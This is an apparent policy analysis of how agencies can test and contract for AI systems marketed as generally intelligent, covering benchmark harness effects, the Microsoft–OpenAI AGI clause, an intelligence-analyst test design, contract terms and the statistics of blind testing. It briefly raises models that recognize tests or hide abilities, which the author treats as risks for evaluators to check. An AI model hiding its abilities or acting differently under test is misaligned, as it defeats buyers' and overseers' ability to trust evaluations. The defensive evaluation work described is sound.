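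The best model scored 0.5 percent when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that with these features an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of a game in which, according to the leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first.

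Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they describe different systems. An agency has to specify which system it is buying, particularly if its classified network does not support the features behind the higher score.

Scores on the older puzzles have also risen. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) listed no system above 3 percent in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in results released on December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85 percent on them, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent on the newer games with a special setup.

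Even a perfect score would not settle whether a model meets the foundation's own definition of AGI. The foundation describes the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and it releases a harder test when models catch up. That makes sense for research, but a contract needs a test that stays the same until someone has passed or failed it.

OpenAI has not treated the result as proof either. Its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch, but the company did not officially declare AGI, as Bauschard (2026) pointed out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that the company had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

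### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

Microsoft and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to agree on how to tell when AGI had arrived, because their partnership from 2019 covered only "pre-AGI" technology and OpenAI's charter defined AGI in one sentence. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows their attempts to make the definition more precise. Under a 2023 agreement that the press later reported, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. An accountant could check that figure, but a company could reach it with a narrow product that sold very well.

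In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the experts or the criteria they would apply.

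The arrangement lasted six months, and the panel had nothing to verify because OpenAI never declared AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies.

An expert panel still needs criteria to judge against. Government buyers can use experts to grade a written analysis or settle a dispute over a score. If they ask experts whether a product is generally intelligent, each answer will depend on that expert's definition. Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, ended up with a date and a cap on payments, which both companies can apply without a theory of intelligence.

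### What current measures show about breadth

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a narrower idea than general intelligence, but it covers a wide range of real work. Its 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, include architecture, product design, video, games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

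An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three human evaluators compare the two pieces of work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The designers first tried detailed scoring checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them.

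In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2 percent, so its successes were mostly on the cheaper jobs. The agents did well at some sound editing, image generation and report writing. On other projects they delivered corrupt files, or an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer still citing the 2.5 percent figure after even a year would have badly underestimated what was on sale. But Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half of the projects. Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra about 21 percent, which means it failed to match the freelancer's work on about four in five projects, even though it scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and learns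 unfamiliar games faster than most people.

Even a score of 100 percent on the index would leave much of an intelligence analyst's work untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, as well as work that evaluators cannot judge right away. Analysts do all three when they ask collectors for more information, argue over drafts with colleagues, and make forecasts that nobody can score for months.

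### Writing the requirement for an analyst

Suppose a vendor says that its system can do any task that an all-source intelligence analyst does. Such an analyst combines intercepts, imagery, reports from human sources and public information into a judgment that an official can use. This claim is much narrower than a claim of general intelligence, but it is still too broad to test.

The buyer first lists the tasks that the claim implies, using the agency's job descriptions, training courses and a sample of last year's work. The vendor should not write the list, because it would choose the tasks its system does best, but it should confirm in writing that the claim covers each item. If the vendor asks to remove forecasting, for example, the buyer learns before any testing that the vendor is no longer claiming the system can do any task.

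Next, the buyer groups the tasks into families that call on similar skills and defines the population from which each family's test cases are drawn. For sorting incoming reports, the population might be every daily batch that one regional desk received over a year, from which the tester draws batches at random. The buyer also fixes the test conditions, including the languages, the time limit, the share of reports that are late or garbled, and whether the system can reach the internet. The conditions have to cover both the model and its harness, meaning the tools and settings around it, because a harness can move a score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent.

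The human baseline comes from experienced working analysts at similar desks, since the claim is about their job. The ten members of the public who tried each ARC game would be the wrong comparison, as would a sample of adults with a secondary education. The analysts should do the same cases with the same reports, tools and time. The buyer has to measure their performance because an agency may not know how often its own people miss an important report. Taking analysts away from their desks is probably the most expensive part of the test.

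Pass marks can be relative to the baseline or absolute. A relative mark suits forecasting, because nobody can predict everything and the practical alternative to the system is a human forecaster. An absolute mark is better for citations, because a made-up source can mislead an official however careless the human analysts are. Each family needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a failure in a critical one. For example, a system that scores 97 on five families and 55 on a sixth, such as warning of an attack, still averages 90.

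Finally, the buyer holds some families back entirely and names them only after the vendor has frozen the system, meaning that nobody may change the model, its instructions or its tools. New cases from a known family are not enough because, as *ARC-AGI-3* explains, a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles like the public ones and then train on the solutions. The foundation therefore made its private games different in kind from its public ones. It also found that special preparation carries over poorly. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and stayed at 0 on another.

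The buyer should write the reserved families before the freeze and leave a sealed copy with a third party. The vendor can then check that the buyer did not pick them after noticing the system's weak points. Each reserved family works only once, because the vendor can prepare for it afterward, so the buyer needs new ones for each replacement model it tests.

The analyst claim might yield four announced families and two reserved ones. The pass marks are illustrative, and an agency would set its own based on the consequences of each kind of error.

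| Task family | What the system has to do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Pick out the reports in a day's batch that bear on a stated question | Finds 95 percent of those that senior analysts marked essential, with no more false picks than the median analyst |
| Source checking | Spot reports that look independent but repeat a single source | Finds 90 percent of them, with no more false alarms than the median analyst |
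| Written assessment | Answer an official's question in two pages, using mixed reports | Graders who do not know the author rate it at least equal to an analyst's paper in half the cases; 99 percent of citations support the text |
| Forecasting | Give probabilities for events in the next 60 days | Brier score no worse than the median analyst's |
| Deception (reserved) | Notice that an adversary has planted a consistent false story | Notices as often as the median analyst, with no more false alarms |
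| New source (reserved) | Learn an unfamiliar report format from a manual and use it a week later | Matches analysts who had the same manual and study time |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. The events must be in the future, because a model's training data may include past ones. This family therefore takes at least two months to test, longer than Hegseth's 30-day target. An agency could test faster by using events in the next two weeks, but it would learn little about longer-range forecasts.

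### Results that refute the claim but justify a purchase

The system might pass all four announced families but detect the planted story in 4 of 20 cases in the deception family, while the median analyst detects it in 11. It might also learn the new report format as well as the analysts do on the first day, but lose most of what it learned within a week.

The claim that the system can do any analyst's task is false, because one clear failure on a fair task refutes it, provided the performance gap is too large to be chance. The system may have done poorly on the two task families the vendor didn't know about because the vendor had prepared for the others, or because the system happens to be weak at those two. The buyer can reject the broad claim without knowing which explanation is right.

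The vendor can still make the narrower claim that the system can sort one desk's daily reports and flag those that share a source, while an analyst makes the judgments. Such a system could be well worth buying if analysts spend much of the day reading reports that turn out not to matter. The price should reflect the hours it saves, not the salaries of the analysts the vendor offered to replace. Trials with real users are needed to establish whether it saves those hours.

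The written assessments are harder to decide on because the system passed that family but failed on deception, so an adversary's false story could get into its papers unnoticed. The buyer might accept first drafts for an analyst to check against the sources, but not finished assessments. Separate pass marks do not show how a weakness in one family affects another, so someone who knows the work has to judge that.

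Choosing the narrower claim after seeing the results is also risky. Suppose a useless system has a one-in-ten chance of passing each family by luck. Its chance of passing at least one of six is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent, so a buyer who picks whichever family it passed could easily buy a useless system. The buyer should either write down the acceptable narrower claims in advance or retest the surviving claim on new cases.

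If the system passed all six families, the buyer would have strong evidence of six useful abilities, two of which the vendor could not have prepared for. No finite test can prove that a system can do "any task", so the contract should have the vendor promise those six abilities and the buyer pay for them.

### The missing operating conditions

Some safety specialists doubt that agencies can adequately assess general-purpose models. After the Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, reporters asked the CDAO how it had vetted the models. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that an official replied that the department would assess risks during prototyping. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that military and safety-critical systems had always needed an independent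 assessment of their "fitness for use". She said that, judging by the public test results, the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual defense standards.

Khlaaf was discussing much weaker models than today's, so that last judgment may be out of date, but her point about fitness for use still holds. An engineer who certifies a brake starts with the vehicle's weight, its speed and the state of the road, and then works out what could go wrong within those limits. A general-purpose model has no such limits, because people can ask it for almost anything. Khlaaf did not put it this way in the interview, but until someone defines the operating conditions, an assessor cannot judge whether the model is fit for use, because they cannot say which errors would be dangerous or how often they would occur.

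Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop of a similar worry that people might use the models for intelligence analysis and operational plans, with serious consequences when the models generated false information. He favored experimenting with them, but thought operational use required both the companies' test results and the government's own ability to test.

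The usual reply is that the buyer can supply the missing conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo by one of its fellows, proposes that the Pentagon test models before awarding contracts, on tasks and in simulated environments that match particular missions and regional commands. The tests would measure, for example, accuracy in identifying objects in satellite images, speed under pressure, and performance when an enemy tampers with the data. Burnell and colleagues, who designed the most general of the tests above, also call it "absolutely critical" to evaluate a system on the work it will do.

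The analyst test follows this approach. It specifies a desk, its languages, its network and its time limits, so an assessor can estimate error rates under those conditions. But the reply concedes much of the objection, because the buyer approves a short list of uses and never establishes that the model is safe for general use. Staff with a chat window can easily go beyond the list. Shanahan was sure that people in the Pentagon were already using such models without permission.

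Khlaaf also warned that small errors in routine work can add up and affect important decisions. A buyer who sets a separate pass mark for each step can miss this. If a system finds 95 percent of essential reports, and a later step handles 90 percent of those correctly, only about 86 percent get through both steps when the errors are independent. The buyer therefore has to test the whole chain as well as its parts. The buyer also has to keep to the approved uses. If the desk later wants the same model to recommend targets, that use needs a seventh task family, with its own conditions and pass mark, before anyone acts on the recommendations.

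## Contract rights that make a test possible

The analyst test needs a frozen system, cases the vendor has not seen, and a vendor that cannot stop the test when the scores look bad. A buyer has the best chance of securing these conditions before award, while several companies still want the work and each knows that a rival may accept terms it refuses. After award, only one company can supply the system, and the standard terms for commercial products require both sides to agree in writing to any contract change. A vendor that expects to do badly can therefore decline a new test or charge heavily for it.

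Agencies have learned the same lesson about data. GAO describes a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) program that used AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Officials had not obtained the necessary rights at award, so they could not share the results with other federal and state agencies. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out which data and intellectual property rights they needed. The managers still wanted more training afterward.

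### Levels of access

A vendor's demonstration shows only that something produced the right output at least once. The audience has to trust the vendor about how the examples were chosen, how many rehearsals failed, and whether the software did the work. In Montgomery's case, according to his colleagues, an employee at a keyboard did the work instead.

With remote access, the tester chooses the questions, sends them to the vendor's servers and records the answers. The tester can send thousands of questions, enough to measure an error rate. But the vendor controls the servers, so it could route the test to a better model than customers get, change the model halfway through, or have people help with the answers. Even an openly labelled substitution can mislead. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in a public ranking, where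 it came second. The version Meta released publicly ranked far lower. The vendor also sees every question in a remote test and could use them to train its next model.

Running a copy of the software on government machines with no connection to the vendor rules out hidden outside help and silent updates, and keeps the test questions private. The tester can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the software's files that changes if anyone alters them. If the hash is the same six months later, the files haven't changed. The tester still has to trust the vendor about how it made the model, including whether the training data contained similar questions.

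The deepest access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behavior, and logs of what the system did. Testers with the weights can look for internal signs that the model recognizes a test, or train a copy further to find out whether it has abilities it did not show. They can use logs of its searches and other steps to tell whether it worked out an answer or looked it up. They also need the training data to check for contamination, and a company can publish the weights without releasing this data. Even with all of this access, nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is generally intelligent, so testers still have to give it the analyst's cases.

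A copy of the system on government machines gives the buyer most of what it needs to test a claim about performance. Access to the model's weights matters more when the buyer fears that the system is hiding something. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, questions whether the Pentagon gets the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance. The department keeps its inventories of AI projects secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it gets that data.

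### Terms to write into the contract

The contract first has to identify what the vendor is selling. If the vendor delivers a copy of the model, a hash of its files identifies it. For a hosted service, the parties can list the model's dated name, instructions, tools and settings, but the tester cannot hash files on someone else's servers. The best available check is to send the same private questions again later and see whether the scores have changed by more than chance would explain. The contract should also bar the vendor from changing any listed item during the test, except for urgent security repairs, which it must report.

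After the test, the buyer needs notice of changes and time to examine the replacement while the old model is still available. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives a commercial example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. That 61-day window would cover the 60-day forecasting family in the analyst test, leaving one day to score it and dispute the result. An agency that depends on forecasts might ask for 90 or 120 days of overlap.

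Tying payment to the test protects the budget and also gives a company that knows its claim is weak good reason not to bid. Suppose a vendor has to spend $8 million before the test and receives nothing if it fails. A vendor with an 80 percent chance of passing breaks even at a price of $10 million, because 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, while one with a 10 percent chance needs $80 million. This does little to deter someone like McCormick, whose bomb detectors cost almost nothing to make, since even a small chance of payment covers his costs. Charging vendors for failed tests would help deter such sellers. A small honest company may be unable to risk $8 million, so the buyer could pay it a modest sum on delivery and the rest on passing.

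The buyer should also own the test scores and logs, and the vendor should promise not to keep the test questions, train on them or let its staff study them. That promise matters most for a hosted model, because the questions have to pass through the vendor's computers.

The contract should explicitly permit the government to share the test findings. Some software companies' licenses forbid customers to publish benchmark results, and officials who worry about exposing trade secrets may say nothing even when they could legally speak. The contract can state that any federal agency may see the test report, with the vendor's secrets removed. Someone also needs a duty to share the findings, because the CIA did not warn the Air Force about Montgomery even though it needed no vendor's permission to do so.

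Finally, the contract should state what happens if the system fails the test. The buyer might reject it, pay less for a narrower use agreed in advance, or allow one retest on new cases at the vendor's expense. The contract should not allow unlimited retests, because even a useless system would eventually pass one by luck.

### What the standard rules provide

The main government-wide guidance on buying AI is memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to GAO, OMB directs agencies to include contract terms on testing, privacy, competition and risk management, and to settle who owns the data and intellectual property. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the vendor cannot obtain and that closely resembles the data the system will handle in use. But the memorandum only encourages agencies to test a product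 before awarding the contract. It also exempts AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence work, weapons and the command of forces, so at the Pentagon it applies to buying a payroll chatbot but not a targeting aid.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's long-standing inspection clause for fixed-price supplies is stronger. It lets the government test a product at any stage, including during manufacture, and reject it or demand corrections if it does not conform to the contract. Once the government accepts a product, it loses most of these rights unless there was fraud, a gross mistake amounting to fraud, or a latent defect, meaning a fault that a reasonable inspection would not have found. An agency that skips an obvious test may therefore have trouble getting a remedy later for defects the test would have revealed.

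The government has fewer rights when it makes commercial purchases. It may test what the company submits for acceptance and can ask for repair, replacement or a lower price if it does not conform. But the commercial rules have traditionally had agencies rely on the company's own quality checks before then, and the government normally gets the same software license as the public.

These rules are changing, so a contracting officer has to check which version of a clause is in the contract. Agencies have been buying under rewritten text since the president ordered an overhaul of the regulation in 2025, and the formal rulemaking has reached its second round, which covers the part on commercial products (see the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). Other transaction agreements contain none of these clauses unless the parties write them in, so a buyer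 who does not negotiate a right to test may not have one.

GSA filled some of the gaps in 2026 with a clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause took effect on October 19, while formal rulemaking continues. The June draft was meant for GSA's government-wide contracts, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, so a military office that orders through one of these contracts could benefit from the clause. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. A vendor therefore cannot use those terms to cancel a right the clause gives the buyer.

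*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, safety, bias and other qualities, and may suspend its use at any time. Zava adds that the government can test the system as government users have it, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the means. Testers still have remote access, but the vendor would find it harder to show them a different product from the one users get. A vendor might object that "automated" excludes papers graded by human experts, so a buyer who wants the written part of the analyst test should specify it separately.

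The protections against model changes have gaps. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the buyer try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company makes the model, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. The contractor must also report a change that makes the model materially less truthful or weakens its safeguards, but it has seven days after identifying the change to do so, and analysts may have used the altered model for weeks by then.

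The contractor must supply a summary of recorded steps and sources for systems that act on their own. Under the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Testers can use it to check what a system did, but they would be unwise to rely on it to explain why.

The Pentagon has demanded the right to use models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic resisted. That right would not help testers, because a vendor could grant it in full and still refuse to let anyone examine the model.

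### GAO's findings on requirements, testing and lessons

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble defining requirements and contract terms and deciding how to test. Maven's managers, who had struggled to hold vendors to weekly deliveries, are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts. Officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, said universal AI tests do not yet exist because the services vary so much.

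Agencies also need staff who can write good contract terms. Department of Veterans Affairs officials buying AI to help decide benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. A contractual right to full access to a model's weights is of little use if nobody on the agency's staff can examine them.

The same department retired a tool called SoKat in January 2023, before it entered full use. The tool searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, and officials had decided it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. This result was useful because the department had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide, but nobody wrote down the lessons.

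FEMA's officials likewise noticed that their damage-assessment model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for other FEMA staff, and the agency extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026. OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge, including model contract language, through GSA's online repository. GAO recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, GSA and VA require their staff to collect lessons for the repository, and all four agreed.

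A repository entry could help an official who has never heard of a product's earlier failure, if the contract allows the first buyer to describe that failure. It would not have stopped Liberatore, who already knew about the doubts.

### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights may be the product of billions of dollars of research, and a company cannot recall a stolen copy. Storing the weights in more places creates more opportunities for theft. Government systems are vulnerable too. Hackers took the background-check records of more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management in a breach discovered in 2015. Instructions, training methods and data can also be trade secrets, and an outside tester may work for a competitor next year.

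Companies also warn that demanding terms will leave the government with worse products. The software trade group BSA told GSA that the agency's June draft would "limit federal access to cutting-edge AI products and services". PSC (2026), a contractors' association, objected to passing obligations down to the developers of open-weight models, who may have no dealings with the government. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that even after the final version appeared, the Alliance for Digital Innovation thought several provisions could keep technology companies out of the government market.

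These groups have an interest in lighter terms, but GSA accepted some of their points. The June draft's documentation rules already exempted trade secrets, and Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists that exemption among the draft's protections for contractors. The final clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system at 25 percent of the affected order. Much of the public dispute concerned data ownership, political bias and duties for subcontractors, so it is weak evidence that capable companies would refuse a fair performance test.

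A buyer can often test a vendor's claim without obtaining the vendor's secrets. The vendor could install an encrypted copy of the model that government testers can run but not read, or let a few cleared specialists examine the weights at the vendor's site. Independent evaluators need their own access agreements. If the vendor refuses every version of a test, its claim may still be true, but the buyer has no more reason to believe it than before.

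### Remedies after the fact

If a vendor lied, the government can sue under the False Claims Act. The law covers false claims for federal money made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and it applies to other transaction agreements as well as ordinary contracts. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. Employees who know of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, usually 15 to 30 percent, so someone who has watched colleagues rig a demonstration has a strong reason to speak up.

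The lie also has to be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full despite actually knowing that a contractor has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that sees a system fail and accepts it anyway weakens its own case. A court would also struggle to decide whether a vague claim such as "our system has general intelligence" was false, though it could readily decide whether a company had invented a test score.

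Cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may expose a vendor's false claims, but the SEC brings them to protect investors, not to get an agency's money back. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over claims about AI that the SEC said were false. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed its purchases. They alleged that workers overseas made the purchases by hand, a kind of substitution that a customer with only remote access cannot see.

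The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, brought a case against Evolv Technologies that involved sales to public bodies. Evolv sold schools a scanner that it claimed used AI to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings, faster and with less labor than a metal detector. The FTC's November 2024 complaint alleged that the scanners had missed weapons and stopped students over ordinary items such as laptops. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner and stabbed another student. When school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, its false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

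A school could have found much of this out by having people walk through the scanner with knives, laptops and empty bags. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect, and to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. By then, those schools had waited from about 17 months to more than two and a half years to be able to cancel, depending on when they signed.

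## Blind tests, sample sizes and the strength of evidence

An agency with a contractual right to test a system must decide how many cases to run, where to set the pass mark, and how much a pass should raise its confidence in the claim. These decisions depend on how likely the claim was to be true before the test and on what could make a poor system look good.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1,000 vendors each make a claim that has a 5 percent chance of being true, so that about 50 of the claims are true and 950 are false. The agency's test passes 90 percent of the systems whose claims are true and 10 percent of those whose claims are false. The 140 passes then consist of 45 true claims and 95 false ones. A buyer who knows only that a system passed should be about 32 percent sure of its claim, because 45 ÷ 140 is about 0.32. Bayes's rule gives the same figure:

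P(true, given a pass) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32

The test is decent. If the claim had started at even odds, one pass would have made it 90 percent likely to be true. An unlikely claim needs more evidence because far more claims of that kind are false, so more false ones will pass the test.

If the agency tests the 140 claims that passed again on new cases, about 40.5 of the true claims and 9.5 of the false ones pass, which raises the buyer's confidence in a passing claim to 81 percent. Passing a third test raises it to 97 percent.

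These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that a system whose claim is false has the same 10 percent chance of passing the second test whether or not it passed the first. This assumption fails when test data leaks. If the 95 false claims passed because the vendors had obtained the questions, and the second test uses the same leaked set, all 95 pass again. A tenth of the true claims fail by chance, so the buyer's confidence in a claim that passes both tests is 30 percent, down from 32 percent after the first. If the leak explains only half of the false passes, confidence after two passes is 44 percent instead of 81. A buyer should therefore ask where a second agency got its questions before counting its result as new evidence.

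### How many clean trials

Some claims concern rare failures, such as a promise that a system will mistake an ambulance for a military truck less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 trials (exactly 2,995) with no failures.

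Twenty perfect examples in a vendor's demonstration are compatible with a system that fails about one time in seven. If a system has no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises that limit to about 1 in 630, and the tester would need roughly 4,750 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. The tester has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because anyone who can stop when the results look good can make almost any system look reliable.

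The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 drone flights. Images from one flight share the same weather, camera and terrain, so a system may get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. In the worst case the tester effectively has 30 trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 10 percent. Rare conditions also leave the tester with few trials. If 60 of the 3,000 images show snow and the system makes no errors on them, the upper limit in snow is still about 5 percent, and an agency that sends the system to the Arctic should use that figure. The average error rate is irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs, because an adversary who finds one image that fools the system can use it every time.

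Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure is very rare. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft. This is partly why mathematical proof appeals to vendors and buyers.

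### Setting the pass mark

Suppose a vendor claims that its system sorts reports correctly 95 percent of the time, but the agency worries that the real figure is 85 percent. The agency tests the system on 100 cases. By chance, an 85 percent system will sometimes get 90 right, and a 95 percent system will sometimes get only 91, so every pass mark produces some false acceptances and some false rejections. The agency can choose the mark that minimizes the expected loss from the two kinds of error.

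| Chance that the claim is true | Cost of false acceptance, relative to false rejection | Cheapest pass mark | Good system passes | Weak system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 91 | 97% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9 times | 93 | 87% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 9 times | 96 | 44% | 0.04% |

In the last row, the pass mark is higher than the performance the vendor promised, so a system that performs exactly as promised will fail more often than not. The buyer needs more cases. With 400 cases and a pass mark of 364, fewer than one in 1,000 good systems will fail and fewer than one in 1,000 weak systems will pass, so the buyer no longer has to trade one error against the other. This takes four times as much labelling and analyst time, but the added cost is usually small compared with that of the contract.

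A missed report and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, even within a single test. How heavily to weigh each error is a judgment about the mission, and the people who would be harmed should help make it.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested commercial algorithms on data their makers cannot see. Its face recognition tests grew out of a series that began in 2000. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers against government photographs such as visa pictures and mugshots. NIST limits how often they may submit, because developers can learn a little about the hidden photographs from each score.

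In 2018 NIST reported the results of testing 127 face recognition algorithms from 39 developers on 26.6 million photographs. The best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014. Buyers could trust this improvement because NIST had measured it independently of the vendors.

A year later NIST reported that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. An average over all the photographs would have hidden this difference. The good scores also came mostly from clear, front-facing portraits. In January 2020, after a face recognition search on blurry video from a shop camera, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed.

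### A blind test, step by step

On July 27, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a program of the same kind for AI models in general, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). It is small and voluntary, but its published rules cover most of the steps a defense buyer would have to take.

The tester begins with sequestered data, which the vendor has never seen and cannot obtain. AITE gets its data from outside organizations, which submit a dataset nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. NIST's public safety test has 3,000 sets of three video frames, and the model must decide whether each set shows an emergency. The sets date from April 2026. The only model with published scores came out in fall 2025, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, so it cannot have trained on them. A defense agency can get the same assurance by using cases that arose after it froze the system.

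Next, the vendor delivers the frozen system and leaves. In AITE, a developer submits a model that works with NIST's interface, and NIST runs it. Nobody from the company chooses the examples, restarts a run that is going badly, or interprets the model's output for the scorer. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the tester cannot fully enforce these restrictions.

Every system then gets the same instructions, which in the public safety test are a single fixed prompt. The tester should also run each case more than once, because many models give different answers to the same question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, shows how to separate that inconsistency from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models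 averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about simple tables, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, while on logic problems they were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. A buyer can avoid using a system for the kinds of question it always fails, but can do much less about unpredictable failures.

Repeating a test does not add independent questions. Running 600 questions five times yields 3,000 answers, but n in the 3/n bound should still be 600. Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A buyer nearly always wants the second figure, which is less certain, so two models that clearly differ on the test may not clearly differ on the population.

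AITE needs no graders at the end, because software compares each answer with labels that people assigned earlier. Written intelligence assessments do need graders, who should not know who or what wrote each paper. Staff can put the human and machine papers into one format and shuffle them, and two graders can mark each paper separately. Afterward the graders should guess which papers came from the system. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding failed, and their opinion of AI may have affected the marks.

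The scoring rule has to be in writing before anyone sees a result. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) assigns a false alarm 20 times the cost of a miss and assumes that 1 percent of clips show an emergency. The resulting score, for which lower is better, is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

The multiplier is 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. A model that never reports an emergency misses all of them and scores 1, so a model that scores above 1 is worse than having no model.

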